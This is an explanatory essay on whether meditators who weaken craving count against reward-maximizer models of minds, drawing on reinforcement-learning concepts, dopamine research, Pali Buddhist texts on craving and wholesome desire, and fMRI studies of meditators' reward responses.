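# Meditation, craving and the reward-maximizer model of minds

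## What does it mean to say that a mind maximizes reward?

A reward-maximizer model explains a mind's behaviour as getting, or trying to get, as much reward as possible. Such models are common in neuroscience and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed in 2021 that reward maximization is enough to explain intelligence. Glukhov objected in *Reward is not enough* (2022) that reward maximization does not explain perception, language or imitation, among other things.

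People who train themselves out of craving seem hard to explain with a model that says minds maximize reward. Craving (*taṇhā* in Pali, the language of the early Buddhist texts) is the urge to prolong a pleasant feeling or end an unpleasant one once it has arisen. Buddhist practice aims to weaken craving, and many practitioners report that it does.

Gary Weber is one of them, though his training mixed Zen with yoga and Hindu self-inquiry. In Buddha at the Gas Pump's *Gary Weber interview*, he describes 25 years and some 20,000 hours of practice. He looked for his attachments and let them go one at a time. He left his attachment to his two daughters until last, waiting until they were settled at school. Then, during a yoga posture, his running mental commentary about himself stopped. At the time he managed a research group of a thousand people with a budget of $250 million. He went to work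 as usual, and Jeff Warren's *The Neuroscience of Suffering and Its End* (2014) reports that no one noticed the change.

Weber still prefers green tea to black, would rather be warm than cold, and pulls his hand out of a fire. He says pleasures are keener than before, but once one is over there is "no big longing to get it back again". He was speaking from memory, years afterwards, to a host who shares much of his outlook. Other people have given similar reports. Martin's *Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences* draws on interviews of six to twelve hours with 319 adults who described lasting changes of this general sort. These are also self-reports, and Martin selected the participants because they reported such changes.

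Whether Weber counts against the reward-maximizer model depends on what the model says, and the phrase covers several different claims.

### Reward, return and value

In reinforcement learning, reward is the number an agent receives at each step. In neuroscience it is an outcome that the brain's learning and motivation systems treat as good. Neither definition mentions pleasure. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, define the subject as learning how to act so as to maximize a numerical reward signal, and what the agent has to maximize is the total over time, not the next payment. Researchers call that total the return:

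return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1. An agent that maximizes return will give up a small reward now for a large enough one later, so giving something up is not by itself evidence against the model.

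Value is the return an agent predicts from a situation or an action. Once an agent has learned values, it can act without planning by comparing the situations within reach and moving to the one with the highest value. Things that bring no reward themselves acquire value when the agent learns to expect reward to follow them. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* gives the example of a robot trained to fetch orange juice, which learns to assign a positive value to standing beside the fridge. Another example is an Olympic gold medal, a piece of metal that people pursue for years although it doesn't feed them. Much of the appeal of money and praise presumably comes from the same process.

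Agents learn values from the reward prediction error, the gap between the reward predicted and the reward that arrives or comes into prospect. The usual formula is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the situation the agent is leaving, V(s′) the value of the one it enters, and r the reward it collects on the way. If δ (delta) is positive, things have turned out better than predicted and the agent raises V(s). If δ is negative, the agent lowers it.

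Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward of 10 for the dust in a room, which it reaches from a corridor. All its values start at zero, γ is 0.9, and after each step the robot adds half of δ to the value of the situation it just left.

| Step | r | γV(s′) | V(s) | δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First run: corridor to room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First run: cleaning the room | 10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Second run: corridor to room | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | +4.5 |
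| Second run: cleaning the room | 10 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| After many runs: corridor to room | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| After many runs: cleaning the room | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| After many runs: the door is locked | 0 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

On the second run the error has already begun to move back towards the corridor, where the robot gets no reward at all. After many runs the dust is as good as ever and produces no error, because the robot's values predict it exactly. The last row adapts a case from *Frustration due to reward prediction error*. The robot was not due any reward at the moment it met the locked door, yet the error is large, because a reward it had predicted has gone out of prospect. (The same work identifies errors of this kind with frustration.)

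### Dopamine, wanting and liking

The formula matters for brains because certain midbrain cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, behave much as it predicts. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* describes how these cells respond strongly to an unexpected drop of juice. After training in which a pattern on a screen reliably comes before the juice, they respond to the pattern instead. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, adds that when a reward is worse than predicted, the cells briefly fire below their normal rate. On this account, a burst of dopamine tracks a change in prospects rather than how good the juice is. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the hypothesis one of the most influential in neuroscience, "although not without controversy".

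Schultz uses it to build perhaps the boldest reward-maximizer model of the brain. Rodents and monkeys will repeat an action that makes their dopamine cells fire, even when experimenters trigger the firing artificially. (Nobody has run the equivalent test on humans.) If animals are therefore drawn to positive prediction errors, they will pursue better and better rewards until they can find nothing better, because each positive error raises the prediction and the same reward then yields a smaller error. Schultz counts restlessness and greed among the drawbacks. He considers whether people might renounce the demand for "ever more", but thinks this would take enormous energy because it means working against a built-in mechanism.

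Schultz, however, treats reward as subjective. When a monkey was indifferent between a guaranteed amount of juice and a gamble that gave less on average, its dopamine cells responded about equally to both. This definition doesn't rule out a quiet mind as a reward. Schultz also says that he will always go for a good piece of chocolate, even one no better than predicted, simply because he likes it.

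Liking is the pleasure of having a reward, and wanting is the pull towards it. The two usually go together, but *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) argues that the brain produces them by partly separate processes, with dopamine systems driving wanting but not liking. In its account of addiction, drugs make those systems oversensitive in vulnerable people, who come to want the drug more and more without liking it any better. Writers in this field often put "wanting" in quotation marks because, as *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains, the pull need not be conscious, directed at a goal or pleasant. According to *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, urges set off by a cue can persist for years after a person stops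 taking the drug.

Weber describes nearly the reverse of addiction, with sharper liking and very little wanting. If his report is accurate, a person can stop seeking reward and still enjoy it.

### Four readings of the claim

On the *descriptive reading*, a mind maximizes reward if it behaves as if it maximized some reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Such a function is close to what economists call utility. Schultz reports that monkeys' choices meet the standard tests of consistency. For instance, an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. When choices pass such tests, an observer can place the options on a single scale. This reading leaves open what happens inside the animal. It also rules out very little, because an observer who chooses the function after seeing the behaviour can find one that fits almost any behaviour.

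On the *training reading*, reward shapes the agent's internal dispositions through learning. On the *aim reading*, the agent also represents reward and chooses its actions to get it.

*Reward is not the optimization target* illustrates the difference between these last two readings with an example. You go for pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in your brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that it would be fun to see your friends, that the shop is nearby, and that you are hungry and the slice is in front of you. None of these thoughts is about reward. You become more likely to go for pizza again, so the training reading is true of you, but you wanted pizza and company, so the aim reading is false. If you had instead thought "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", learning would strengthen that thought, and if this happened often enough,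 you would become someone who pursues reward itself.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* illustrates the same idea with a fable. An agent acts on her desires while a rather stupid demon watches the reward signal. Whenever the reward doesn't match a desire, the demon edits the desire to fit. If she has ten points of desire for some outcome and it brings minus five points of reward, the demon lowers the desire. Reward governs what she ends up wanting, even if she never aims at it.

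*Reward is not the optimization target* also proposes a way to tell the difference, which is to offer the agent a choice between the reward without the task and the task without the reward. The essay counts an agent that reliably takes the reward as a reward optimizer, whether or not it explicitly represents reward, so the test is somewhat looser than the aim reading. Researchers still dispute how often training produces such agents. *When is reward ever the optimization target* points out that a learning procedure that does not itself optimize reward can still produce a system that does.

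The last reading is the *pleasure reading*, on which the agent ultimately seeks to have pleasant experiences and avoid unpleasant ones. It is the oldest of the four and easy to confuse with the others, because in ordinary English a reward is something nice. The difference shows in addiction of the kind Robinson and Berridge describe, where the drug has thoroughly shaped the person's dispositions even though the pleasure may be mostly gone. *Reward is not the optimization target* nonetheless concludes that people are usually motivated by pleasure, but only weakly. In a footnote, the essay considers a choice between pizza with no pleasure in eating it and the pleasure with no pizza, and guesses that most people would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry.

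Meditation may supply the reverse case, in which great pleasure does little to reinforce the behavior that produces it. Jhāna is a state of deep meditative absorption, and practitioners describe its early forms as intensely pleasant. Astral Codex Ten's *Nick Cammarata on Jhana* discusses an AI researcher who rates it far above sex and can enter it at will, yet often forgets that it is an option. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which pleasure and reinforcement are the same thing.

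### The argument and the reply

With those distinctions in hand, the argument from meditation is short.

1. Some people deliberately weaken their own reward-seeking.
2. A reward maximizer would not do that.
3. So these people's minds are not reward maximizers, and the model fails as a general account of minds.

One real counterexample would be enough for the general conclusion, provided "reward" means the same thing in both premises.

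The main reply is that such people obtain reward by other means.

1. Meditation yields rewards of its own, such as stillness, bliss or relief from distress.
2. For people who keep it up, these come to exceed what they got from their old pursuits.
3. A reward maximizer leaves a smaller source of reward for a larger one.
4. So these people are doing what a reward maximizer would do.

The replacement explanation is that craving for ordinary rewards falls because the practitioner gets reward from another source. If this is right, premise 1 of the original argument is true only of ordinary rewards, since the practitioner's seeking has shifted to the other source without weakening overall.

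Weber makes the reply himself. He asked people who had spent days or weeks in the same stillness to rank it for pleasure against other experiences. They ranked stillness first, psychedelics second, sex third and everyday life last. Otherwise, he says, "nobody would be meditating". He calls the evidence anecdotal, and it came from people he was working with on this practice. Cammarata similarly says that casual sex interests him less now that jhāna is an easier way to get pleasure. But in Asterisk's *Manufacturing Bliss* he also says that he rarely practises jhāna any more, and compares it to water, which stops occupying your mind once you have drunk enough. It would be odd for people to stop using a substitute for their old pursuits unless it had satisfied some need that those pursuits never did.

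On the descriptive reading, premise 2 fails, because we can always write a reward function that ranks a quiet mind above sweets, money and applause, and an agent maximizing that function would behave as Weber does. If the function has to be fixed in advance and includes only food, sex, money and status, premise 2 looks sound again and Weber becomes a real problem for the model. Schultz, who treats rewards as subjective from the start, is not committed to such a narrow list.

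Premise 2 is doubtful on the training reading as well. If reward strengthens whatever thoughts and acts came before it, it can strengthen a habit of getting up early to meditate, and that habit can weaken others. The person need not be maximizing anything. The training reading would have trouble explaining a practice that people kept up for decades without ever finding it rewarding, but Weber did find his rewarding. He had little sense of making progress, but he loved the sitting itself and calls it the sweetest thing he can imagine. Premise 2 has more force against Schultz's upward climb, which is a stronger claim than the training reading alone, because a learner drawn to one positive prediction error after another should not be content with green tea.

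The aim reading makes premise 2 look much more plausible. An agent that chooses its actions in order to get reward has an obvious motive to leave its own pursuit of reward intact, although whether it must always do so is a question for the formal theory. Premise 1 is now the more doubtful one. For 25 years Weber had "this burning feeling that I had to do this", which suggests he had an aim, and the aim he states is to stop his thoughts. He may have been seeking reward and describing it as quiet, or he may have wanted quiet in the way the diner wanted pizza. His testimony is compatible with both.

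Premise 1 is also in question on the pleasure reading, because "reward-seeking" could mean either the pull of craving or the pursuit of a pleasant life. A person who finds craving unpleasant might get rid of it for the sake of pleasure, and Weber says his pleasures have improved. *From self to craving (three characteristics series)* instead ties craving to the desire to have pleasant feelings or avoid unpleasant ones, and holds that people also have another kind of motivation that doesn't involve craving. If that is correct, someone who lost craving could keep acting without seeking pleasure at all, and premise 1 would be true in the sense the argument needs. Not everyone who meditates has Weber's experience. Some Western Buddhists in *The varieties of contemplative experience* reported difficulties that included losing desire for activities they had once enjoyed and losing motivation to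 pursue goals, sometimes along with changes in how they worked and dealt with other people. It is hard to say that better pleasures had replaced the old ones for them.

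## What do Buddhist texts say is given up, and what takes its place?

The Pali Canon is the scripture of the Theravāda school, the main form of Buddhism in Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia. Its discourses tell monks to get rid of some kinds of wanting and to develop others. They don't recommend a general loss of desire like the one some of those Western Buddhists reported. The discourses also place craving at a specific point in a sequence of mental events, so we can say fairly exactly what a successful practitioner has stopped doing.

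### From feeling to craving

The sequence begins with contact, the meeting of a sense organ, an object and awareness of it. Contact produces feeling tone (*vedanā*), the pleasant, unpleasant or neutral quality of the experience. Feeling tone leads to craving, and craving to clinging (*upādāna*, literally "fuel"). Webster, in *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon* (2005), describes craving as reaching for an object and clinging as refusing to let go of it. He also quotes a longer version, in which craving leads to searching, then to getting, and after several more steps to possessiveness, avarice and guarding possessions, after which people argue and fight.

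The discourses distinguish craving for sense pleasure, craving to go on existing and craving not to exist. Webster connects the craving not to exist with the wish to avoid whatever is unpleasant, so "craving" covers wanting to avoid things as well as wanting to have them.

Buddhadhamma's *The Buddhist Teachings on Desire*, by the Thai scholar-monk P. A. Payutto, illustrates where a person can break the sequence from contact to feeling to craving. Two boys hear a radio for the first time. One is delighted, imagines how popular a radio would make him, pesters his parents for one and thinks of stealing it if they refuse. The other enjoys the sound too, but he wonders how the machine makes it and what a radio is good for. He looks for a technician and may end up wanting to build a radio himself. Contact and feeling are the same in both boys, who differ only at the next step. Payutto holds that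 feeling leads automatically to craving unless something interrupts it. Understanding can interrupt it, as when a person realizes that a melodious sound is an alarm.

The simile of the two arrows applies the same idea to pain. In Buddhism Today's *Sallatha Sutta*, the Buddha compares an untrained person in pain to a man hit by one arrow, the bodily pain, and then by a second, the worry and grief he adds to it. A trained disciple still has pleasant, painful and neutral feelings, but is hit by only the first arrow. According to the old commentary, in the notes to dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya*, the second arrow lands an inch or two from the first and hurts more. The discourse also says that the untrained person turns to sensual pleasure because he knows no other escape from pain, and the commentary counts concentration as such an escape.

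So the texts do not ask anyone to stop finding things pleasant, and a person who still enjoyed green tea without longing for more of it would fit them well. It is tempting to equate feeling tone with liking and craving with wanting. The match is imperfect, though, because Robinson and Berridge describe a wanting that grows while the pleasure stays flat, whereas in the Buddhist sequence craving depends on feeling. A Buddhist could answer that an addict's craving follows the unpleasantness of going without the drug. That answer is less convincing for urges that a cue sets off years after the person has quit. (The psychiatrist Judson Brewer reads the sequence differently, as an early description of reinforcement learning.)

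### Craving and chanda

Buddhism teaches the abandonment of *taṇhā*, but the Pali Canon also tells monks to arouse *chanda*, a desire or wish to act that can be wholesome. Payutto thinks that translating *taṇhā* as "desire" has misled people, including many Buddhists, into concluding that Buddhists should want nothing.

Payutto's main illustration is a dirty floor. Sarah wants the house to be clean, so she sweeps it, and she enjoys both the sweeping and the clean floor. Harry doesn't care about the floor, but his mother has promised him sweets if he sweeps it. He may find the work irritating, and she may have to watch him to make sure he does it properly. If he could get the sweets without sweeping, he would. Payutto concludes that craving is more often a motive for inaction than for action. He gives the same analysis of a janitor who cleans only for his $300 a month. Cleaning causes a clean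 building, but the salary comes from an agreement between people. A janitor who wants only the money therefore has a reason to look for an easier way to get it, such as theft.

This is close to the test from *Reward is not the optimization target*, which offers an agent the reward without the task and the task without the reward. Harry takes the sweets, while Sarah would presumably sweep without being given anything. If reward means a pleasant feeling, a person who acts from craving in Payutto's sense fits the aim reading, and a person who acts from chanda does not. However, the training reading fits both children equally well. Sarah enjoys sweeping, and that enjoyment may have made her a person who sweeps.

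Payutto also explains what pleasure is for. He says figuratively that the body needs food but cannot feed itself, so it offers people delicious tastes as a reward for eating. A person who eats only for the taste eats too much delicious food and too little dull food. Payutto treats sex similarly, as a pleasure that gets people to reproduce but that they learn to pursue while avoiding reproduction. On this view, someone who craves mistakes the incentive for the purpose. By contrast, a person who eats from chanda wants the body to be healthy and stops when it has had enough.

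The Canon does not separate the two terms this neatly. Payutto acknowledges that *chanda* can refer to any desire, and that he reserves it for the wholesome kind for convenience, a usage the later commentaries support. In one discourse the Buddha calls chanda the root of suffering. Webster notes that sensual chanda heads the standard list of hindrances to meditation, while the chanda to make spiritual progress heads a list of the bases of spiritual power. Craving is bad almost everywhere, but the *Nettipakaraṇa* describes a skilful craving that leads to its own abandonment. Webster considers all this "a partial map" rather than a complete classification.

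He also warns against sorting desires by their objects alone. Two people may want the same drug, one for acute pain and the other for fun. A single person's motives can also be mixed. In one of Payutto's examples, someone resolves to eat only enough to be healthy, which is chanda, and then looks forward to being prettier than another woman, which is craving. Either motive could lead her to eat the same sensible meal, so an observer could not tell from the meal alone which one she had.

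An arahant is a person who has ended craving completely, and critics have long asked why such a person would do anything. Payutto answers that arahants act from wisdom and compassion. They have nothing left to achieve for themselves, so they attend to the welfare of others, and tradition lists unremitting chanda among the qualities of a Buddha. Chanda takes the form of compassion towards people who are suffering and equanimity towards people who need to manage by themselves, as when parents stand back and let a toddler practise walking. Arahants still get hungry, and they eat because the body needs food. Webster agrees that even an arahant may have chanda, for instance when compassion leads him to teach. Payutto bases this account on scripture, not observation, so it shows what the tradition expects of awakened people but not whether any of them live up to it.

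### The paradox of desire

If desire is the problem, wanting to be rid of it seems to be part of the problem too. Philosophers debated this puzzle in the journal *Philosophy East and West* between 1978 and 1980. John Visvader began by remarking that anyone who tries to give up all desires must first acquire another, the desire to give them up. Herman's *A Solution to the Paradox of Desire in Buddhism* (1979) turned this remark into an argument, which runs roughly as follows.

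1. Wanting to be free of desire produces some further desire.
2. Wanting to be free of desire is itself one of the desires that the Buddhist is trying to eliminate.
3. So is the further desire that it produces.
4. Therefore a Buddhist who wants to be free of desire will never succeed.

Herman thinks this failure is useful. He draws on Madhyamaka, a school of Mahāyāna philosophy, for the idea that there is no path to nirvana (*nibbāna* in Pali, the end of craving and suffering) and no goal to reach. A devotee who has worked through the texts and practices, and who truly sees that there is no way out, lets go of the whole project. That letting go either leads to nirvana or is nirvana. The earlier efforts were not wasted, because they brought the devotee to this point.

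Alt, in *There Is No Paradox of Desire in Buddhism* (1980), replied that the conclusion does not follow. Whales and elephants are both mammals, but that doesn't mean mammals cannot die out. Similarly, the wish to be free of desire may be a desire like any other and still come to an end. It should end by itself, because a person who has given up all other desires has satisfied it, and satisfying a desire eliminates it. Alt also complained that Herman never explains what the further desire is a desire for. Against Visvader, he argued that someone told to jump must first bend his knees, and isn't disobeying by moving downwards. Likewise, a beginner may well feel anxious about whether he can live up to the Buddhist precepts, and this may add to his suffering for a time, but Alt expects the anxiety to fade as his practice improves.

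Visvader (1980) argues in *Reply to Wayne Alt's "There is no paradox of desire in Buddhism"* that knee-bending is the wrong comparison, because an instruction to jump doesn't forbid bending the knees, whereas an instruction to have no desires does forbid the desire to have none. Visvader prefers the case of a man who must get rid of all his tools and acquire no more, but finds he can do so only by buying a tool-carrier. He carries everything out and then puts down the carrier too. Desire is harder to give up, because eliminating particular desires leaves "the desiring mind" that produced them. A student who has made progress by wanting it may not notice that he is still desiring, or may try to stop by wanting to stop. Visvader thinks the absurd demands of Zen teachers, such as to express the truth without speech and without silence, are useful here.

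In *Ah, but there is a paradox of desire in Buddhism*, Herman (1980) explained that he had meant a practical impossibility, not a logical one. He argued that the desire for a teacher ends when you find one, but the desire for desirelessness is "doomed to frustration". He compared this to what the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism, that people who aim too directly at pleasure tend to miss it.

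The comparison does not fully support Herman's argument. In the passage he quotes, Sidgwick denies that pursuing pleasure has to be futile, and recommends only that people sometimes put the aim out of sight. Similarly, trying hard to fall asleep keeps people awake, but people who want to sleep usually manage it by going to bed and turning off the light. Alt is right that neither opponent shows that the goal is unreachable. Visvader's desiring mind is the more serious difficulty, because a person can satisfy one desire after another and still keep the habit of producing them.

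Webster, who took up his study because of these articles, thinks they largely rest on a mistake, because Buddhism does not seek to end all desire. The participants had already accepted part of this point. Visvader expects an enlightened person to go on wanting to drink tea, take a walk or help others, and Alt grants that nobody could lose all desires if basic needs count as desires. But part of the puzzle remains even on Webster's account, because he holds that a practitioner must finally give up the desire for nibbāna too.

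### Relying on craving to abandon craving

The Canon contains a version of this debate. In *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, a visitor asks Ānanda, the Buddha's attendant, what the holy life is for. Ānanda says that its aim is to abandon desire, and that the method includes concentration founded on desire. The brahman objects that such a path would never end, because nobody can abandon desire by means of desire. In reply to Ānanda's questions, he agrees that he had wanted to come to the monastery that day and that the desire subsided once he arrived. Ānanda says that an arahant's desire to become an arahant likewise subsided once he became one.

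This is essentially Alt's argument, and Visvader's objection applies to it. The brahman's desire to reach the monastery ended when he arrived, but he then presumably wanted to talk to Ānanda. Fulfilling a desire ends it but doesn't prevent the next one. In the discourse, the arahant avoids this only because, as Ānanda describes him, he has already destroyed what ties people to further existence. The trip to the monastery doesn't explain how he did that.

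The word for desire in this exchange is *chanda*. The commentary interprets the desire the monk abandons as craving, but Payutto thinks Ānanda means the same wholesome desire throughout. In his view, people should drop craving as soon as it arises but act on chanda until they have done what they set out to do and no longer need it.

*The Nun*, discourse 159 in the Book of Fours, makes the bolder claim that a monk can use craving to abandon craving. A nun who, Payutto explains, has fallen in love with Ānanda sends him word that she is gravely ill. Ānanda visits her and tells her that the body comes into being through food, craving, conceit and sexual intercourse. A monk relies on food to abandon food, since he eats just enough to support his practice. He relies on craving when he hears that another monk has attained liberation and hopes to attain it himself, and this hope later helps him abandon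 craving. Conceit can help in a similar way, when he thinks "Then why not me?", but sex cannot. The nun gets up from her bed and confesses. Tan (2005), in *The Discourse to a Nun (on Craving)*, calls this an early mention of sublimation, the channelling of an unacceptable impulse into acceptable activity.

Payutto accepts using craving to motivate practice, provided the practitioner switches from craving to chanda along the way. If he doesn't, the attempt has failed. Payutto's example is Nanda, the Buddha's half-brother, who became a monk and then pined for his sweetheart. The Buddha took him to see the nymphs of a heavenly realm and guaranteed him their company if he kept up his practice. Nanda practiced hard to win the nymphs, came to see what the practice was for, and became an arahant. Payutto says that the Buddha seldom used such promises, and that parents who use them carelessly raise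 children who will do nothing good without a reward.

Nanda's story is a legend, but it clearly illustrates how the aim reading could be true of someone at the start of training and false at the end. At first he chooses his actions to get a reward. Those actions change him, and he no longer wants the reward by the time he would receive it.

Robert Morrison, in an article that Webster discusses, gives craving "two cheers", arguing that without it nobody would take up the spiritual life. Webster answers that this would follow only if craving were the only kind of desire, and chanda seems to him a much more plausible motive. He accepts that craving can get a person started. He also thinks it is better to grasp at spiritual truth than at the suffering of one's enemies, but that this does not make grasping good.

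### Does a better pleasure take over?

Several canonical texts support the replacement explanation, and the most explicit is *The Lesser Mass of Stress*, number 14 of the Middle Length Discourses. Mahānāma, a householder and cousin of the Buddha, has long understood that greed defiles the mind, but he still feels greed and asks why.

The Buddha replies that sensual pleasure can still tempt a disciple who clearly sees how much trouble it brings, until he attains "a rapture & pleasure apart from sensuality", or something more peaceful. He says this was true of him too before his awakening. He then describes the trouble at length. A man who works for a living puts up with heat, cold and mosquitoes. If he earns nothing, he grieves, and if he grows rich, he worries about losing his wealth to kings, thieves, fire, floods and hateful heirs.

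According to the translator's notes, the other pleasure belongs to the first two levels of jhāna. Whether jhāna acts as a reward in the brain is a separate question. The Buddha claims to be beyond temptation only when he has both the insight and the pleasure, so the text doesn't support the idea that either is enough alone. In this discourse, sensual pleasure loses its appeal partly because another pleasure replaces it and partly because the person comes to value it less. The second change is closer to the relearning explanation.

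Later in the discourse the Buddha meets some Jain ascetics who refuse to sit down because they believe pain burns off their past misdeeds. They tell him that pleasure has to come through pain, since otherwise King Bimbisāra, who lives in greater pleasure than the Buddha, would attain it. The Buddha asks whether the king could stay motionless and silent and feel pure pleasure for seven days and nights. They admit that the king couldn't do so for even one. The Buddha can do it for seven, and they concede that he has the more pleasant life. Verse 290 of the *Dhammapada*, a well-known collection of sayings, offers similar general advice that a reward maximizer would also accept, which is to give up a lesser happiness on seeing a greater one.

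In Access to Insight's version of the *Bahuvedaniya Sutta*, number 59 in the same collection, the Buddha ranks ten pleasures, calling each more refined than the one before.

| Pleasure | What the discourse says of it |
| --- | --- |
| Sensual pleasure | Comes from agreeable sights, sounds, smells, tastes and touches |
| First jhāna | Rapture and pleasure, with thinking still present |
| Second jhāna | Rapture and pleasure, with thinking stilled |
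| Third jhāna | Rapture fades, leaving equanimity and bodily pleasure |
| Fourth jhāna | Neither pleasure nor pain |
| Four formless states | Infinite space, infinite consciousness, nothingness, and neither perception nor non-perception |
| Cessation | Perception and feeling stop |

The first four rows of the table fit the replacement explanation very well, but pleasure in the ordinary sense ends at the fourth jhāna, and in cessation, the highest-ranked state, the meditator feels nothing. The Buddha expects other teachers to find this odd, and his answer is that he does not count only pleasant feeling as pleasure. The translator's notes to *The Lesser Mass of Stress* suggest that the seven days in the Buddha's contest with King Bimbisāra refer to this same cessation, which would mean that the pleasure he won with was not a feeling.

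In discourse 34 of the Book of Nines, Sāriputta, one of the Buddha's chief disciples, calls nibbāna pleasant, and a monk asks how there can be pleasure where there is no feeling. Sāriputta answers that the absence of feeling is just what is pleasant about it. He adds that for a meditator in any of these meditative states, thoughts belonging to a coarser state are an affliction, as pain is to a healthy person. On this account, a state ranks higher because it contains less disturbance, not more delight. In a verse in *Handful of Leaves*, an anthology of discourses, the Buddha likewise says that he knows liberation from the stilling of feelings.

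A defender of replacement can reasonably say that relief from disturbance is a reward, but the pleasure reading then needs a very broad sense of "pleasure". If a state without feeling counts as the greatest pleasure, then "pleasure" means something like "what is best", and saying that people seek pleasure means little more than saying that they seek what they judge to be good. The descriptive reading has less difficulty here, because a reward function can assign its highest number to any state, including cessation.

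*Not of the Flesh* ranks pleasure from the senses lowest and the pleasure of the first three jhānas above it. The highest pleasure arises when an arahant reflects that his mind is free of passion, aversion and delusion. In this text, then, awakening does bring pleasure, and a better one than jhāna. But the arahant must already be free to feel it, so it cannot be what replaced his craving, although the prospect of it might have encouraged him along the way.

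The tradition also treats attachment to refined pleasure as a fetter, so replacing sensual pleasure with refined pleasure isn't the goal either. Webster describes the non-returner, a practitioner one stage short of arahant who will not be reborn in this world. The non-returner has given up sensual desire but still has a passion for the worlds of form and formlessness, the realms of rebirth that tradition associates with jhāna and the formless states. Even a passion for the Buddha's teaching can hold someone at this stage. Payutto adds that wanting nibbāna as a source of pleasure or eternal life is craving, and that this craving gets in the way of reaching it. By these standards, someone who had only replaced sex and money with jhāna would have made great progress but would not have reached the goal.

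Some of these are claims about psychology that could turn out to be false. If what the Buddha tells Mahānāma is right, people who see the drawbacks of their habits but have no other source of pleasure should relapse more often than people who have both. One could also find out whether Sarah keeps sweeping when nobody pays her. Other claims are mainly about value. Payutto maintains that chanda never aims at anything bad, and when a well-meaning act does harm, he blames poor understanding or the presence of craving. No observation could count against this, because he uses the word only for wholesome desire. The ranking of pleasures is also at least partly a judgement of worth. In the text, the ranking comes after a monk and a carpenter disagree over whether there are three kinds of feeling or two, because the carpenter counts neutral feeling as a subtle pleasure. The Buddha says that both are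 right, and that he has also taught other counts, ranging from five to a hundred and eight.

Mahāyāna Buddhism, the family of traditions dominant in East Asia and Tibet, changes some of this by making concern for others part of the goal from the beginning. Its ideal is the bodhisattva, who seeks awakening for the sake of all beings. Tantric writers treat passion itself as something a practitioner can use. Webster quotes one tantra to the effect that whatever binds the world can also release it, and he doubts that the Pali texts go so far. Ānanda allowed the nun food, craving and even conceit as means to the end, but not sex, which some tantric texts include.

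## What happens to the brain's reward signals in people who meditate?

If the Buddhist account is right, experienced meditators still find things pleasant but no longer react by reaching for more. Their brains might therefore respond less to the prospect of a reward but normally to the reward itself. Researchers have looked for this pattern mostly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). It measures changes in blood oxygen, which roughly indicate which parts of the brain are working harder, but it does not measure dopamine.

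Three brain areas matter most here. The striatum, which lies deep in the brain and includes the caudate and putamen, receives much of the dopamine that the midbrain releases. Its activity usually rises when people expect a reward or get an unexpected one. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, becomes more active when people judge something to be worth having. The insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, responds to taste, breathing and other signals from the body.

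### Waiting for money

Kirk, Brown and Downar (2015), in *Adaptive neural reward processing during anticipation and receipt of monetary rewards*, scanned 34 meditators and 44 matched non-meditators during a standard money game. A cue shows how much is at stake, the player waits for a target and presses a button as quickly as possible, and the screen shows whether the player has won. In ordinary players, activity in the lower striatum rises with the amount on offer. *Neural mechanisms underlying reward processing and social cognition* replicated this result in a Japanese sample.

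While they waited for the money, the meditators had less activity in the caudate than the non-meditators and more in the rear of the insula. When the money arrived, they had less activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Kirk, Brown and Downar conclude that meditators are less susceptible to monetary incentives.

But the meditators played the game just as well. If money motivated them less, we might expect them to press the button more slowly or miss more targets. Perhaps they wanted to do the task properly whatever it paid, like Payutto's Sarah, who sweeps the floor without needing sweets. Or both groups may have wanted the money equally, and the caudate difference may reflect something else, such as how vividly people imagined winning.

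### Juice that comes late

Kirk and Montague (2015), in *Mindfulness meditation modulates reward prediction errors in a passive conditioning task*, used a task in which participants only have to swallow. Each participant lies in the scanner with a tube in their mouth. A yellow light appears on the screen for one second, and six seconds later a pump delivers 0.8 millilitres of fruit juice. After 45 repetitions, the participant's brain should predict juice six seconds after the light.

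Then, in a third of the trials, the experimenters delay the juice. The light comes on as usual, but no juice arrives at six seconds, which should produce a negative prediction error. The juice arrives at ten seconds, when the person no longer has much reason to expect it, which should produce a positive one. The amount of juice is the same in every trial, so only the timing is surprising.

Kirk and Montague compared 28 meditators, mostly from a Zen centre in the southwestern United States, with 30 non-meditators of similar age, education and income. The meditators had practised for ten years on average. In the non-meditators, activity in the putamen rose when the late juice arrived and fell when juice did not arrive on time. In the meditators, neither change was visible until the researchers greatly lowered the statistical threshold. The rear of the right insula responded more strongly to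 the juice in meditators than in non-meditators, whether the juice was on time or late.

The meditators' striatum could respond to the juice. In the first run, when the juice was new, the putamen, which is part of the striatum, responded about equally in both groups. The visual cortex also responded equally to the light, so the meditators had not simply shut their eyes and withdrawn, and nobody had told them to meditate in the scanner.

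People who have meditated for ten years may have been unusual before they started. Kirk, Pagnoni and colleagues (2019) therefore randomly assigned 55 people to one of three conditions before giving them the juice task (*Short-term mindfulness practice attenuates reward prediction errors signals in the brain*). Seventeen took an eight-week mindfulness course. Eighteen took an equally long control course of muscle relaxation, stretching and talks on topics such as sleep and time management. The other 20 took no course, but an experimenter told them just before the scan to focus on their breathing. This last group helps show whether paying attention to the breath in the scanner is enough to change the results.

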